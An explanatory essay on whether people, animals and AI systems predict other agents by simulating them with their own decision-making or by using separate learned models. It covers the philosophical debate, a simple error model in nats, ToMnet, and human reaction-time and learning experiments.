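# Do Non-Human Minds Simulate Other Agents? The Evidence and How to Test It

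## What it means to simulate another agent

An agent deals with others better if it can anticipate what they will do. People do this all day, mostly without noticing, and since the 1980s philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about how. Some think people use their own minds as a working model of someone else's, while others think they draw on stored knowledge of how minds work. The same question arises for animals and trained AI systems, which also predict what those around them will do.

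A chess player whose opponent has just lost a knight can try to predict the opponent's next move in three ways. She can imagine being in the opponent's position and ask herself what she would play. She can use what she has learned from many games about opponents like this one, for instance that they overvalue material and want to exchange queens once they feel threatened. Or she can apply a rule of thumb, "they defend after losing a piece", without considering what the opponent wants or has seen.

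The player is the predictor and her opponent is the target. An agent model is any internal information about the target that the predictor uses to anticipate or influence it. When the player turns the board round to consider the opponent's position, she is using *simulation*, in which the predictor runs its own decision-making machinery on the target's situation and attributes the result to the target. When she draws on what she has learned about opponents like this one, she is using a *separate model*, which is knowledge of how targets behave that does not run through the predictor's own decision-making. Her rule of thumb is a *behavioural rule*, a learned link between a visible cue and the target's next action, with no representation of the target's mental state.

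On most moves the three methods give the same prediction, so it is hard to tell from a correct prediction which one the player used. They give different predictions in unusual cases. Suppose the loss of the knight has opened a line and the opponent can now give checkmate at once. The rule still predicts a defensive move. Simulation predicts the mate, provided the player would see it herself. The separate model predicts the mate only if it includes something like "they want to win, and they spot a mate in one". Or suppose the player is aggressive and the opponent is timid. Simulation without any correction wrongly predicts a counter-attack, because that is what she would play herself. A mistake biased toward what the predictor would do is called an egocentric error.

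A predictor can also use more than one method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a boy who is happy every time he finds a dollar. This generalisation usually works, but people readily see when it would fail, arguably because they check it by simulation, imagining themselves in the boy's place.

### The steps of a simulation

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, describe the mechanism carefully, though they do so to attack it. Normally, a person's beliefs and desires feed a decision-making system, which passes its decisions to the mechanisms that control the body. To simulate someone else, the person takes this system "off-line", disconnecting it from action, and supplies it with pretend versions of the target's beliefs and desires. For the chess player, this takes five steps.

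1. She takes in the opponent's situation: the position from the other side, the clock, whatever else the opponent has to go on.
2. She sets aside her own knowledge and goals. If she has laid a trap, she must reason as though she did not know about it, and she must want the other side to win.
3. She runs her own decision process on what remains, without making a move.
4. She corrects for known differences, such as the opponent's timidity.
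5. She attributes the result to the opponent, so that it becomes an expectation about the opponent's move and not a plan of her own.

In Gordon's version, the predictor makes the correction before the pretend decision, by adjusting the pretend facts and values. Often no adjustment is needed, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* treats this as the default. For example, if a tornado is approaching two people who have both heard the siren, neither needs to put herself in the other's place, because they are already in the same situation.

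Setting aside one's own knowledge is the hard part of simulating another agent. A predictor's real beliefs and preferences keep influencing the pretend ones, so simulationists expect egocentric errors. For example, a player who can't ignore her knowledge of a trap she set will expect her opponent to avoid it, even though the opponent doesn't know it is there.

Simulationists disagree about the last step. Alvin Goldman holds that the predictor must look inward, recognise the simulated state as, say, a belief, and then judge that the target has it. Robert Gordon holds that the predictor needs neither introspection nor the concept of belief, and can find out what the target believes by imagining being the target and asking what the world is like from there. This disagreement matters for creatures and machines that may have no concept of belief, because without one they could complete a simulation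 on Gordon's account but not on Goldman's.

### The dispute between simulation and theory

Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, dates the current form of the argument to 1986, when Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism". Goldman's "Interpretation Psychologized" followed in 1989. The idea is much older, and Gordon traces it to David Hume's and Adam Smith's writing on sympathy. Artificial intelligence researchers had their own version, called simulative reasoning, which Barnden, in *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*, describes as strongly related to the philosophers' theory.

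All three philosophers argued against the theory-theory, the view that people hold a theory of minds. Its defenders compare this theory to the grammar of a native language, which people use constantly but cannot state. The theory consists of principles that link what people perceive, believe, want and do. One such principle might be that if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide on that action. Some theory-theorists think that children develop these principles much as scientists do, by testing guesses against evidence. Others think that much of the theory is innate.

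Stich and Nichols illustrate the contrast with an engineer who wants to know how a new aeroplane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. Building the model costs money, but a person predicting another person already has a model in her own decision-making system. Simulationists emphasized this advantage. Gordon asked why the mind should store a set of laws about how people reason when it already reasons in accordance with them.

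Stich and Nichols reply that although a simulator doesn't have to store information about people, it needs extra machinery to take the decision system off-line, feed it pretend inputs and read its output as a prediction. A theory-user has to store the information, but can apply it with the same machinery it uses to predict falling objects, a task simulation can't help with. They seem right to conclude that neither side gains much from simplicity until someone has working models of both to compare.

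Introspection does not settle the matter either, because how a prediction feels is poor evidence of how the predictor made it. Gordon cited chess players who report that they picture the board from the other side. But Stich and Nichols point out that most people also report a mental walk from room to room when they try to say how many windows their house has, and that answer can only come from stored knowledge of the house. Mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches the same action, later gave simulationists a contested candidate mechanism for automatic cases.

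### Where the two accounts run together

Pure simulation, which uses no knowledge of the target, works only on targets who are like the predictor. Suppose a woman is predicting how an acquaintance will vote, and one candidate seems to her the obvious choice. She then recalls things he has said, how he dresses and what he does for fun, and imagines a rather different person in the voting booth, who picks the other candidate. She used information about him to make that change, so her prediction was no longer pure simulation.

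Daniel Dennett argued that simulation seemed to reduce to using a theory. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. Dennett asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. Heal and Goldman answered that a person is a good deal like other people but not like a bridge. In a passage that Davies quotes, Goldman wrote that a simulation can be accurate without a theory if the process that drives it is relevantly similar to the target's and the two start from relevantly similar states. Frank Jackson objected that the predictor must at least assume this similarity, and that the assumption is itself a piece of theory. But although the similarity must exist for the prediction to succeed, the predictor need not believe in it.

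Goldman's two conditions do limit what simulation can predict, though. A predictor can allow for differences in what the target knows or wants by changing the inputs to its own decision process, but this isn't enough when the target's process is different. Heal gives the example of someone who has taken a drug. To predict how it will affect his state of mind, a predictor needs information about the drug, which it can't get by reasoning in his place. Heal therefore reserves simulation for rational transitions between thoughts, and many philosophers now favour some mixture of simulation and theory.

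If a theory of minds were so detailed that it reproduced the predictor's own decision process step for step, consulting the theory would be hard to distinguish from running the process. Heal described a mind with two decision mechanisms that follow exactly the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. She thought that a prediction from the second mechanism should still count as simulation, and that the definition should not mention mechanisms at all. Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that simulation is essentially reuse, so the predictor must use the same mechanism it uses in its own case. If simulation means running one's own decision-making machinery, as in the chess example, then Hurley is right and Heal's second mechanism is a separate model, however well it matches the first. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft consider a single mechanism more likely in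 people, partly because it is more economical. That argument is weaker for a trained AI system, because training could in principle produce two copies of the same routine.

The boundary between simulation and theory blurs further if people make their own decisions by consulting an internal theory of rational choice, as Jerry Fodor believed they do. A predictor who runs her decision-making off-line would then be using a theory and simulating at the same time. In *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, Ravenscroft, a simulationist, sees little danger that simulation collapses into theory for reasoning about what is true. He thinks the danger is very great for reasoning about what to do if such reasoning is Humean, meaning that beliefs move people to act only when combined with desires. Stich and Nichols avoid the problem by classifying cases according to where the theory is located. They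 count a case as simulation if the theory is inside the system that makes the predictor's own decisions, and as theory-theory if it is elsewhere and plays no part in those decisions. They also count any stored body of information about people as a theory, including information in the connection strengths of a neural network, so their "theory" includes nearly everything called a "separate model".

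### Differences that an experiment can detect

The remaining question in the dispute is whether a predictor's predictions causally depend on the machinery that makes its own choices. *Folk Psychology*, which criticizes the simulation view, points out a testable consequence. If human decision-making has a quirk that people are unaware of, a simulator will still reproduce it in its predictions, just as a model in a wind tunnel may do something the engineer never expected. Someone who predicts from a theory will miss the quirk because the theory doesn't include it.

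Stich and Nichols's best-known example is an office lottery with one-dollar tickets. Some buyers were handed a ticket and others chose their own. When the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, buyers who had been handed one asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the scenario to large undergraduate classes, and almost no one predicted the difference. He and Nichols infer that the students were consulting an incomplete theory. This inference is open to doubt, because simulation gives the right answer only with the right pretend inputs, and a student who imagines both roles in turn is not in the position of a buyer who has lived through one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry also calls the force of this line of criticism unclear, because of problems of method and interpretation.

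Egocentric errors are weak evidence for simulation, because a mind that relies on a theory can make them too. A child whose theory of minds is incomplete might assume that everyone believes whatever is true, and would then credit other people with her own knowledge. Stich and Nichols use this possibility to explain why three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks, which require them to credit someone with a belief they know to be false.

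Joint failure is stronger evidence of simulation, because if prediction reuses the predictor's own machinery, damage to that machinery should impair both the predictor's own responses and its predictions of the same responses in others. If the predictor uses a separate model, damage could impair one without the other. *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* calls the question of which camp wins "a pointless exercise" and recommends asking which processes predictors use. This advice is easier to follow with AI systems than with people, because an experimenter can alter the machinery directly.

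### Terms from machine learning

Most of the AI systems in question are neural networks, which are large collections of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training gradually changes these strengths until the network's outputs fit the data or earn more reward. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, so experiments are needed to find out whether it includes anything like simulation.

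An agent's *policy* is the probability that it will choose each action in each situation. In one position, a chess program's policy might give a probability of 0.7 to recapturing, 0.2 to castling and 0.1 to all other moves together. If the predictor and the target have the same policy and face the same situation, simulation gives the target's exact probabilities. The more their policies differ, the more the predictor has to correct the simulated probabilities to match the target's.

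A *recurrent network* reads its input one step at a time and keeps a form of memory, an internal state that is in effect a list of numbers carried from each step to the next. Over a series of games, this state can come to store some information about how a particular opponent plays, even if nobody designed it to.

A *language model* is a network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next word or fragment; software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language model's own decision is harder to identify than a chess program's, because its training text comes from many people who would decide differently. One workable definition is the choice the model makes when a user asks it to choose for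 itself.

Researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads some property from a network's internal activity. For example, a probe might use a chess network's activity to classify the current opponent as aggressive or timid. If it succeeds on games it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use a *causal intervention*. They change the internal activity, say from the pattern for "timid" to the pattern for "aggressive", and check whether the network's play changes as it should against an aggressive opponent. To test for simulation, they would alter the part of the network that produces its own choices and check whether its predictions of others also change.

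People also say that a language model "simulates" when it writes as a certain character would, for example as a nervous beginner at chess. This is *character simulation*, the sense used in the persona selection model, an account of AI assistants in terms of such characters. It describes what the model writes and leaves open how the model produces it, since different processes could produce the same text. The model might work out a good move the way it does for its own play and then weaken it to suit a beginner, which would be simulation in the sense of the five steps. Or it might draw on the many beginners' games and complaints in its training text, without involving its own choice of move.

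## What simulation predicts about errors, time and computing cost

If a predictor uses its own decision-making to anticipate others, its predictions should get worse as the target becomes less like it. Shaun Gallagher objected to simulation theory on these grounds, arguing that people's motives and beliefs vary so much that one's own mind could hardly be a reliable guide to someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simulationists' reply that people are alike enough for simulation to work most of the time, and that egocentric errors are in fact common where they differ. Both sides therefore expect error to grow with this difference, though how fast it grows depends on how much the predictor corrects for it.

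### A model of partial correction

In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon describes simulation as projection followed by correction, in which the predictor starts from her own beliefs and desires and changes them when her predictions go wrong. If she sees a puddle in a stranger's path, she expects the stranger to step round it, because she would. If the stranger is a sprinter in a race, she weighs her own dislike of wet feet against her own wish to win. Gordon argues that she relies on her own attitudes by default rather than suspending them all first, because they are usually a good guide, but that she must change some of them to allow for differences.

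A simple formula, made up here for illustration, captures the idea:

prediction = (1 − c) × own policy + c × learned policy

The predictor's own policy is what it would do in the target's situation, and the learned policy is what it has learned about how this target acts. The number c, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the predictor corrects its own policy toward the learned one. When c = 0, the predictor only projects its own choices onto the target, and when c = 1, it uses only a separate model of the target.

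The formula corrects the simulation's result, whereas a simulator that knows the target's goals can correct the inputs. It should therefore find it easier to predict a target with different goals than one with a different way of deciding, even if both targets' behavior differs equally from its own.

A common measure of the error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln [p(a) / q(a)]

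Here p(a) is the target's true probability of taking action a, q(a) is the predicted probability, and the sum runs over all available actions. The divergence measures how much more surprising the target's choices are, on average, to a predictor that expects q than to one that expects p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero only if the prediction is exactly right, and infinite if the predictor gives zero probability to an action the target sometimes takes. Swapping p and q changes the result, and the target's policy p comes first because the target makes the choices.

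Suppose an aggressive chess player counter-attacks with probability 0.9 and otherwise defends. She meets three opponents, who counter-attack with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. To isolate the egocentric error, suppose she knows each opponent's habits exactly but weights them equally with her own when she predicts, so that c = 0.5. For the opponent at 0.2, she predicts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Her error is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.45), or about 0.26 nats, so on a geometric average she gives his actual choices about 77% of the probability they should have. For the opponent at 0.6 she predicts 0.75, an error of about 0.05 nats, and for the opponent at 0.9 she predicts 0.9, with no error.

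The middle opponent's policy differs from her own by 0.3 and the timid opponent's by 0.7, and her error is almost five times as large for the timid one. This is typical, because small errors measured in nats grow roughly with the square of the difference. Without any correction, her error would be 0.31 nats for the middle opponent and 1.36 nats for the timid one.

These figures also give a meaning to Gordon's comparison of simulation with video compression, which stores only the changes from one frame to the next. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the extra length of a message that records the target's choices using a code designed for the predictor's choices. A predictor that uses itself as the default needs to store nothing about a target just like it, and more about targets that differ more from it.

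### How much a predictor corrects

A predictor may have good reason to correct only partly. If the player treats her own inclination as worth ten observations of a new opponent, then after n real observations the best estimate gives those observations a weight of c = n/(n + 10). This makes c 0.5 after ten observations and 0.9 after ninety. The correction may also vary from question to question. Orhun and Urminsky's *Conditional Projection* discusses a voter who knows that her colleague supports John McCain for president. She can infer that he likes Barack Obama less, but not how much less, and may use her own opinion of the candidates to estimate the difference.

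If c rises with distance, the error curve can flatten or fall, so neither shape rules out simulation. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* (O'Connell, Christakou and Chakrabarti, 2015) cites two studies of people in which egocentric errors were more common for socially close targets than for distant ones. Social distance isn't a difference in policy, but the same arithmetic applies. If the chess player corrects by 0.9 for the timid opponent and by 0.5 for the middle one, she predicts 0.27 for the timid opponent, with an error of only 0.01 nats. Her error is then larger for the middle opponent, who is more like her.

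The direction of the errors is also a test of simulation, because as long as the learned policy is accurate, every simulated prediction lies between the predictor's own policy and the target's. In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) bases her case on errors outside this range. In an experiment by Ruffman, a child and an adult look at a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. A bead is moved out of sight from the round dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, four-year-olds overwhelmingly answer red. A child who simulated the adult might say "green", if she failed to set aside what she knew, or might say that the adult doesn't know. Saxe's explanation is that the children apply a mistaken principle, that ignorant people get things wrong.

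Such errors count against pure projection more than against simulation. Saxe accepts that a simulator could make them if a mistaken theory supplied its inputs, although simulation would then lose its claim to simplicity. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* goes further and argues that simulation theory can explain such systematic errors. *Under Influence* (2016) argues that a simulator also risks mistaking the target's beliefs for its own, as well as its own for the target's, so the predictor's own choices are worth checking after it has predicted someone else's.

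### Resemblance to the average agent

A predictor that never consults its own choices can produce the same numbers as in the chess example. Suppose it has watched many players, who on average counter-attack with probability 0.9. With each new opponent, it starts from this average and corrects halfway. Its predictions are again 0.9, 0.75 and 0.55, because the calculation is the same except that the average policy replaces the predictor's own.

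ToMnet, a network built by Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) in *Machine Theory of Mind*, behaves in this way. It predicts the actions of agents in a small grid world from observations of their behaviour. It never acts there itself, so it has no policy of its own to project. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, wherever it was. In some populations, nearly every agent had one action that it kept repeating, while in others the agents spread their choices more evenly. After training on 1,000 agents from one population, ToMnet combined what it had learned about that population with the observed actions of the individual almost optimally.

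How much ToMnet should infer from a single observation depends heavily on the population the agent comes from. If an agent from the most repetitive population moves left once, the best estimate of the probability that it will move left again is 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the most varied population. A network with the wrong expectations will therefore misjudge an agent badly, and ToMnet did predict agents from its training population better than agents from others, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its errors depended on how far the target was from the agents it had learned about, without any reference to a self.

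A person's own attitudes are hard to separate from the average person's. Krueger (1994) points out that a person is more likely to hold a popular attitude than an unpopular one, so people who assume that others agree with them are often right. An observer may also seem to understand a particular person when she knows only what people are generally like. Personality researchers therefore statistically remove the average person's profile from the comparison. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* calls the accuracy that remains distinctive accuracy, and the accuracy that comes from knowing the typical profile normative accuracy.

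The same subtraction can help here if the predictor differs from the average agent. Suppose the chess player counter-attacks with probability 0.9 in a population whose average is 0.3, and the timid opponent does so with probability 0.2. If the correction goes only halfway to the true value, a simulator, which starts from the player's own 0.9, predicts 0.55 for the opponent, and a predictor that starts from the average predicts 0.25.

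The starting point for judging what someone else feels need not be an agent. Yik, Wong and Zeng (2019), in *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences*, found that people's judgements of what others felt shifted towards irrelevant numbers the experimenters had given them. People generally correct too little from a starting point, so a study that treats incomplete correction as evidence of simulation has to show that the correction started from the self.

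### Changing the predictor

Suppose the aggressive player is an AI system, and researchers retrain it to counter-attack with probability 0.5 without changing anything it has learned about its opponents. If it simulates with c = 0.5, its prediction for the timid opponent falls from 0.55 to 0.35, although the opponent plays as before. If it uses a separate model or a behavioural rule instead, its prediction doesn't change. For the separate model, this is true whether the original prediction was an accurate 0.2 or a 0.55 skewed towards the average player.

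| Target's probability of counter-attacking | Simulator's prediction before retraining | Error (nats) | Simulator's prediction after retraining | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The retrained simulator gets better at predicting the timid opponent and worse at predicting the aggressive one, whom it used to predict perfectly. If retraining had only improved or damaged its general ability, its errors would tend to move in the same direction for all three opponents. The size of the shift also gives the strength of correction, c. The simulator's prediction moved by 0.2 when its own policy moved by 0.4. Dividing the first shift by the second gives 1 − c, so c is 0.5.

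This is much better evidence than an error curve, but only if the retraining changes the network's own choices without separately changing its knowledge of others. The same connections may underlie both, so changing one may also change the other. The network might also use its new behaviour as evidence about how agents in general behave. Its predictions would then follow its own policy even though they came from a separate model of agents.

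A separate model can learn from the predictor's behaviour alone. *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (2022) trains an observer network to interpret behaviour using examples of its own agent's actions. The network's predictions would probably lean towards that agent's habits, even though it doesn't run the agent's decision system to make them. If researchers changed the decision system without retraining the observer, the observer's predictions would stay the same.

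### Time spent on correction

Correction may also take time. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* (Wundrack, Prager and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a series of adjustments away from one's own perspective. A larger gap between that perspective and the other agent's requires more adjustment, and the remaining error depends on where the predictor stops.

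Suppose each adjustment halves the remaining gap, and the chess player stops once the gap is below 0.1. She needs no adjustments for the opponent like herself, two for the middle one and three for the timid one. If she has to answer after one adjustment, c is 0.5, and after two it is 0.75. A simulator like this should therefore be slower with targets unlike itself and more egocentric when hurried. *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation* reports that people answer more slowly when the difference between self and other is larger.

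Slower answers alone don't show that the correction started from the self, since a predictor that adjusts away from the average agent would also be slower with unusual targets. Many neural networks do the same amount of computation for every input, so their response times wouldn't differ between targets. The prediction applies to systems that can vary their effort, for example by searching further ahead or writing out more reasoning.

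### Targets that look further ahead

A target can also be hard to simulate because its choices take a lot of computation. Suppose it has b options at each turn, looks d turns ahead and picks the best sequence of moves it finds. To simulate it, the predictor has to examine about b^d sequences. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a target that looks two turns ahead considers about 900 sequences, and one that looks four turns ahead considers about 810,000. Good chess programs skip sequences that can't affect the result, which slows the growth but leaves it exponential. If the target chooses by simulating the predictor, the predictor needs even more computation, because it has to simulate a simulation of itself.

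Simulation fails when the target's choice depends on looking further ahead than the predictor can. For example, a predictor that looks four turns ahead in chess might see a free pawn but miss that taking it loses a rook on the sixth turn. The predictor would take the pawn, so it expects a target that looks six turns ahead to take it too, but the target leaves it alone. Pretending to have the target's beliefs and goals doesn't help, because the predictor still can't look six turns ahead.

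If the target looks only two turns ahead and the predictor can search further, the predictor must limit its search to match. Otherwise it will expect the target to avoid traps that the target can't see, which is also an egocentric error, but about ability.

A predictor that uses a lookup table avoids the search. It records what the target did in each kind of situation and finds the matching entry, which takes no longer when the target thought hard. However, the table needs a lot of data. With two possible actions and n observations of one kind of situation, the expected error is about 1/(2n) nats, so ten observations leave an error of about 0.05 nats. Reaching that error in a thousand kinds of situation takes 10,000 observations, and the table still has no entry for a new kind. A simulator needs no examples of the new kind of situation, as long as it can make a decision there itself.

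A separate model that generalises well needs fewer examples than one that stores a table. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted fast predictions, so they trained ToMnet to infer an agent's character directly from its behaviour, without a long calculation each time. In their second experiment, the agents planned the best route to the objects they preferred. ToMnet's predictions broadly matched what these agents did, although it had no built-in planner. A separate model can learn the results of planning during training and reproduce them later with little computation. Using little computation to predict a complex target therefore suggests that the predictor is not simulating it step by step.

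Heavy computation or high error on complex targets is weaker evidence of simulation, because such targets are harder to predict by every method. An agent that looks six turns ahead responds to details that an agent looking less far ahead ignores, so a separate model of it needs more examples and a behavioural rule needs more exceptions. Complexity can also make prediction easier, for instance when there is only one good move and both players are strong enough to find it.

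Complexity is also difficult to vary by itself. Changing how many possible futures an agent's planner tries out is a convenient way to vary it, but an agent that plans less also acts differently, so its divergence from the observer's own policy changes too. *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* tested its observer on agents whose planner tried out fewer futures, and these agents took up to four times as long to find their targets. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) varies the planner in the same way.

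Some targets are harder to predict partly because their choices are more random, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence already corrects for this. A perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.67 nats per choice when an opponent counter-attacks with probability 0.6, but 0.33 nats when the probability is 0.9. The divergence measures only the loss above that minimum, whereas the percentage of correct guesses also depends on the opponent's randomness. To account for the rest of the difficulty, researchers can train a comparison network that has no policy of its own on the same observations of the same targets. If its errors rise just as steeply, researchers have no reason to explain the rise by simulation.

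Here too, changing the predictor is more informative. If researchers cut the predictor's own search from six turns to two, it should lose the ability to predict targets that look three or more turns ahead if it relies on simulation, but not if it uses a separate model.

### Long sequences

Errors in nats add up, so small errors become large when the predictor forecasts many choices in a row. Over twenty choices by the middle opponent, the half-corrected simulator's errors total about 1.1 nats, which means it gives his actual sequence roughly a third of the probability it should. For the timid opponent, the errors total about 5.2 nats, and the simulator gives the actual sequence less than 1% of the probability it should.

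Errors accumulate when the predictor doesn't see the real choices as they happen and must build each forecast on the one before. If it is right 95% of the time at each step and its mistakes are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting all twenty steps of a sequence right. After the first mistake, it may be reasoning about a position that the target never reached. Every method has this problem, but the forecasts should drift in different directions. A simulator's forecasts should come to resemble the game that the predictor would have played, while those of a model built on many players should come to resemble a typical game.

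The table sets out what to expect from a predictor that relies on one mechanism throughout. For simulation, it assumes partial correction.

| Change or condition | Simulation | Separate model | Behavioural rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target less like the predictor | Error usually rises and leans towards the predictor's own choice; falls if correction increases enough with distance | Error rises if the target is unlike the agents in the training data | Error rises if the target responds differently to the cue |
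| Predictor's own policy changes | Prediction shifts the same way, by 1 − c times the change | No shift | No shift |
| Target looks further ahead | Cost grows as b to the power d; fails beyond the predictor's own depth | Cheap once learned, but needs more data | Cheap, but needs more exceptions |
| Predictor's own search depth falls | Fails on targets deeper than the new limit | No change | No change |
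| New kind of situation | Works if the predictor can decide there itself | Depends on how well the learning generalises | Works only if the cue is present and still fits |
| Time per prediction | Longer for targets unlike the predictor, if correction is gradual | Unrelated to the gap between predictor and target | Short and roughly constant |
| Long forecasts | Drift towards the predictor's own course of action | Drift towards what is typical in the training data | Repeat the usual response to each cue |

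## Tests on people and animals

The prediction about time is the easiest of these to test on people, because they can rate themselves and someone else on the same scale while a computer times each answer. Animals can't give ratings, but researchers can record from their neurons or control what an animal experiences before it has to predict what another animal will do.

### Slower answers about people unlike oneself

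Tamir and Mitchell (2013), in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, ran three studies in which participants judged the attitudes of a similar or dissimilar person and reported their own. Participants took longer to rate the other person on items where that rating differed more from their own.

Gradual correction from one's own rating would produce this pattern, whereas someone who looked up what she knew about the other person would have no reason to slow down when he differs from her. An earlier brain-imaging paper, Tamir and Mitchell's *Neural correlates of anchoring-and-adjustment during mentalizing* (2010), argued that people who start from themselves must also have some process that adjusts for differences.

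*Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation* reports the same effect, though the evidence is modest. Twenty people rated how likely they themselves, two fictitious individuals and two social groups were to do everyday things such as cycling to work. Response times were longer when the gap between self-ratings and ratings of others was larger (b = 0.21, p = 0.030), and this relationship did not differ detectably between individuals and groups. The reported t value of 2.18 with 19 degrees of freedom would normally give a p of about 0.04, so the result is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

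Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan (2026), in *The emergence of egocentric biases when comparing others*, found the same pattern in two experiments, with 73 people in one and 45 in the other. They excluded another 36 who did not finish or who scored below 60% on the main task. They preregistered a version of the response-time analysis but later changed the outcome variable and the statistical model, so they describe the analysis as exploratory.

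Their main task is a useful template because the participant's own preferences have no bearing on the right answer. For example, a participant learns that a stranger does some activity more than a familiar person whom she earlier rated at 6. The rules put the stranger at 8, halfway between 6 and the top of the scale. She then decides whether 8 is closer to her earlier rating for city dwellers or to a neutral 5. Participants' own ratings still affected how often they were right, and the distance between their own rating and the stranger's was a better predictor of accuracy than the distance between their own rating and the others in the trial. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the wrong answers leaned towards the participant's own rating, as egocentric errors should. In the 2025 experiment, participants did worst when their own rating was a middling distance from the groups' ratings,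 a pattern that a simple failure to correct for their own rating would not obviously produce.

### Other reasons for slow answers

A participant could also start from someone she knows well, instead of from herself or the average person. If a stranger resembles her sister, she might start with what she knows about her sister and slow down where the stranger differs.

The drift-diffusion model, the subject of Decision Neuro Lab's *Applying the DDM*, suggests how a participant's own preference could slow her answer about a friend even if she didn't start from her own answer and adjust it. In this model, noisy evidence for one answer or another builds up until it reaches a threshold. Suppose that what she knows about her friend pushes her towards "no" at 3 units a second, and her own preference pushes her towards her own answer at 1 unit a second. If she would also say "no" for herself, the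 evidence for "no" builds at 4 units a second. If she would say "yes" for herself, it builds at only 2, so she takes twice as long.

The two explanations differ about what happens early on. *Model comparison to dual-process accounts* notes that anchoring and adjustment is often described too vaguely to model on a computer, but that it does assume the egocentric answer dominates at first, so hurried answers should be more egocentric. *Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences* reports a similar pattern in two studies of how much people assume their political allies are like themselves. Liberals and conservatives did not differ under time pressure, but with enough time liberals assumed less similarity than conservatives did.

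*Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* describes the methodology of the 2013 studies as limited and says their robustness has not been well examined. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports finding no evidence that people adjust in one direction from anchors, which challenges the general theory behind the social version. An experiment that measures response times should therefore also impose deadlines, check the direction of the errors and measure how much each target differs from the average person.

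### Learning what someone else will choose

Ratings measure the final prediction but not how the predictor learned to make it. Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012) studied that learning in *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions*. They had people do the same task twice, once for themselves and once to predict another person's choices.

In the task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two abstract pictures, A and B. On each trial only one of them pays, and one picture pays more often than the other, but she has to discover which. The size of each possible reward is on the screen and changes at random. A simple learner estimates the probability p that A will pay, multiplies it by the reward on offer to get A's value, and usually chooses the picture with the higher value. After each trial it updates its estimate:

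p ← p + η × (r − p)

Here r is 1 if A gave a reward and 0 if it did not, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far one result moves the estimate. The difference r − p is the *reward prediction error*.

In the prediction version, the participant watches another person do the task and earns a fixed reward for each choice she predicts correctly. She believes this person is an earlier participant, but a computer program makes the choices. She can learn from whether the other person's picture paid, and also from which picture he chose. The model that fitted best used both. When he chooses A, its update is:

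p_O ← p_O + η_R × (r_O − p_O) + η_A × (1 − q_O)/K

The subscript O marks quantities that belong to the other person as the participant imagines him. She estimates that A will pay him with probability p_O, and r_O is 1 if A did pay him. The difference r_O − p_O is the *simulated reward prediction error*. She expected him to choose A with probability q_O, so 1 − q_O is her surprise when he chooses A. Dividing this by K puts it on the same scale as the reward error and gives the *simulated action prediction error*. The learning rates η_R and η_A set how much each error counts.

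Suppose, with made-up numbers, that p_O is 0.6, q_O is 0.7, the learning rates are 0.2 for rewards and 0.1 for actions, and K is 1. If he chooses A and is rewarded, her estimate gains 0.08 for the reward and 0.03 for his choice, rising from 0.6 to 0.71. If he chooses A and isn't rewarded, it loses 0.12 for the missing reward and gains 0.03 for his choice, falling to 0.51. His choice adds 0.03 either way because it suggests that he thinks A is worth choosing.

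This model predicted 93% of the choices of 36 participants in a brain scanner, and fitted them better than models with only one of the errors. The simulated reward error correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central part of the front of the brain. The simulated action error correlated with activity higher up and towards the side, in the dorsomedial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and in several other regions. When participants chose for themselves, their own reward errors correlated with activity in the same ventromedial region. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people predict others partly by using their own valuation process, and refine their predictions by watching what the others do.

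The behaviour alone doesn't establish this. A separate model that used the same equations would make the same predictions. The only rival without a simulated person was a learner that ignored the other's decision process and treated his choices as the correct ones for itself. Participants also didn't project their own attitude to risk. Most of them (23 of 36) avoided risk when choosing for themselves, but they correctly predicted a target who was indifferent to it. In a further experiment with 22 people, predictions also followed a target who did avoid risk. In the earlier mixture formula, their correction for risk was close to complete.

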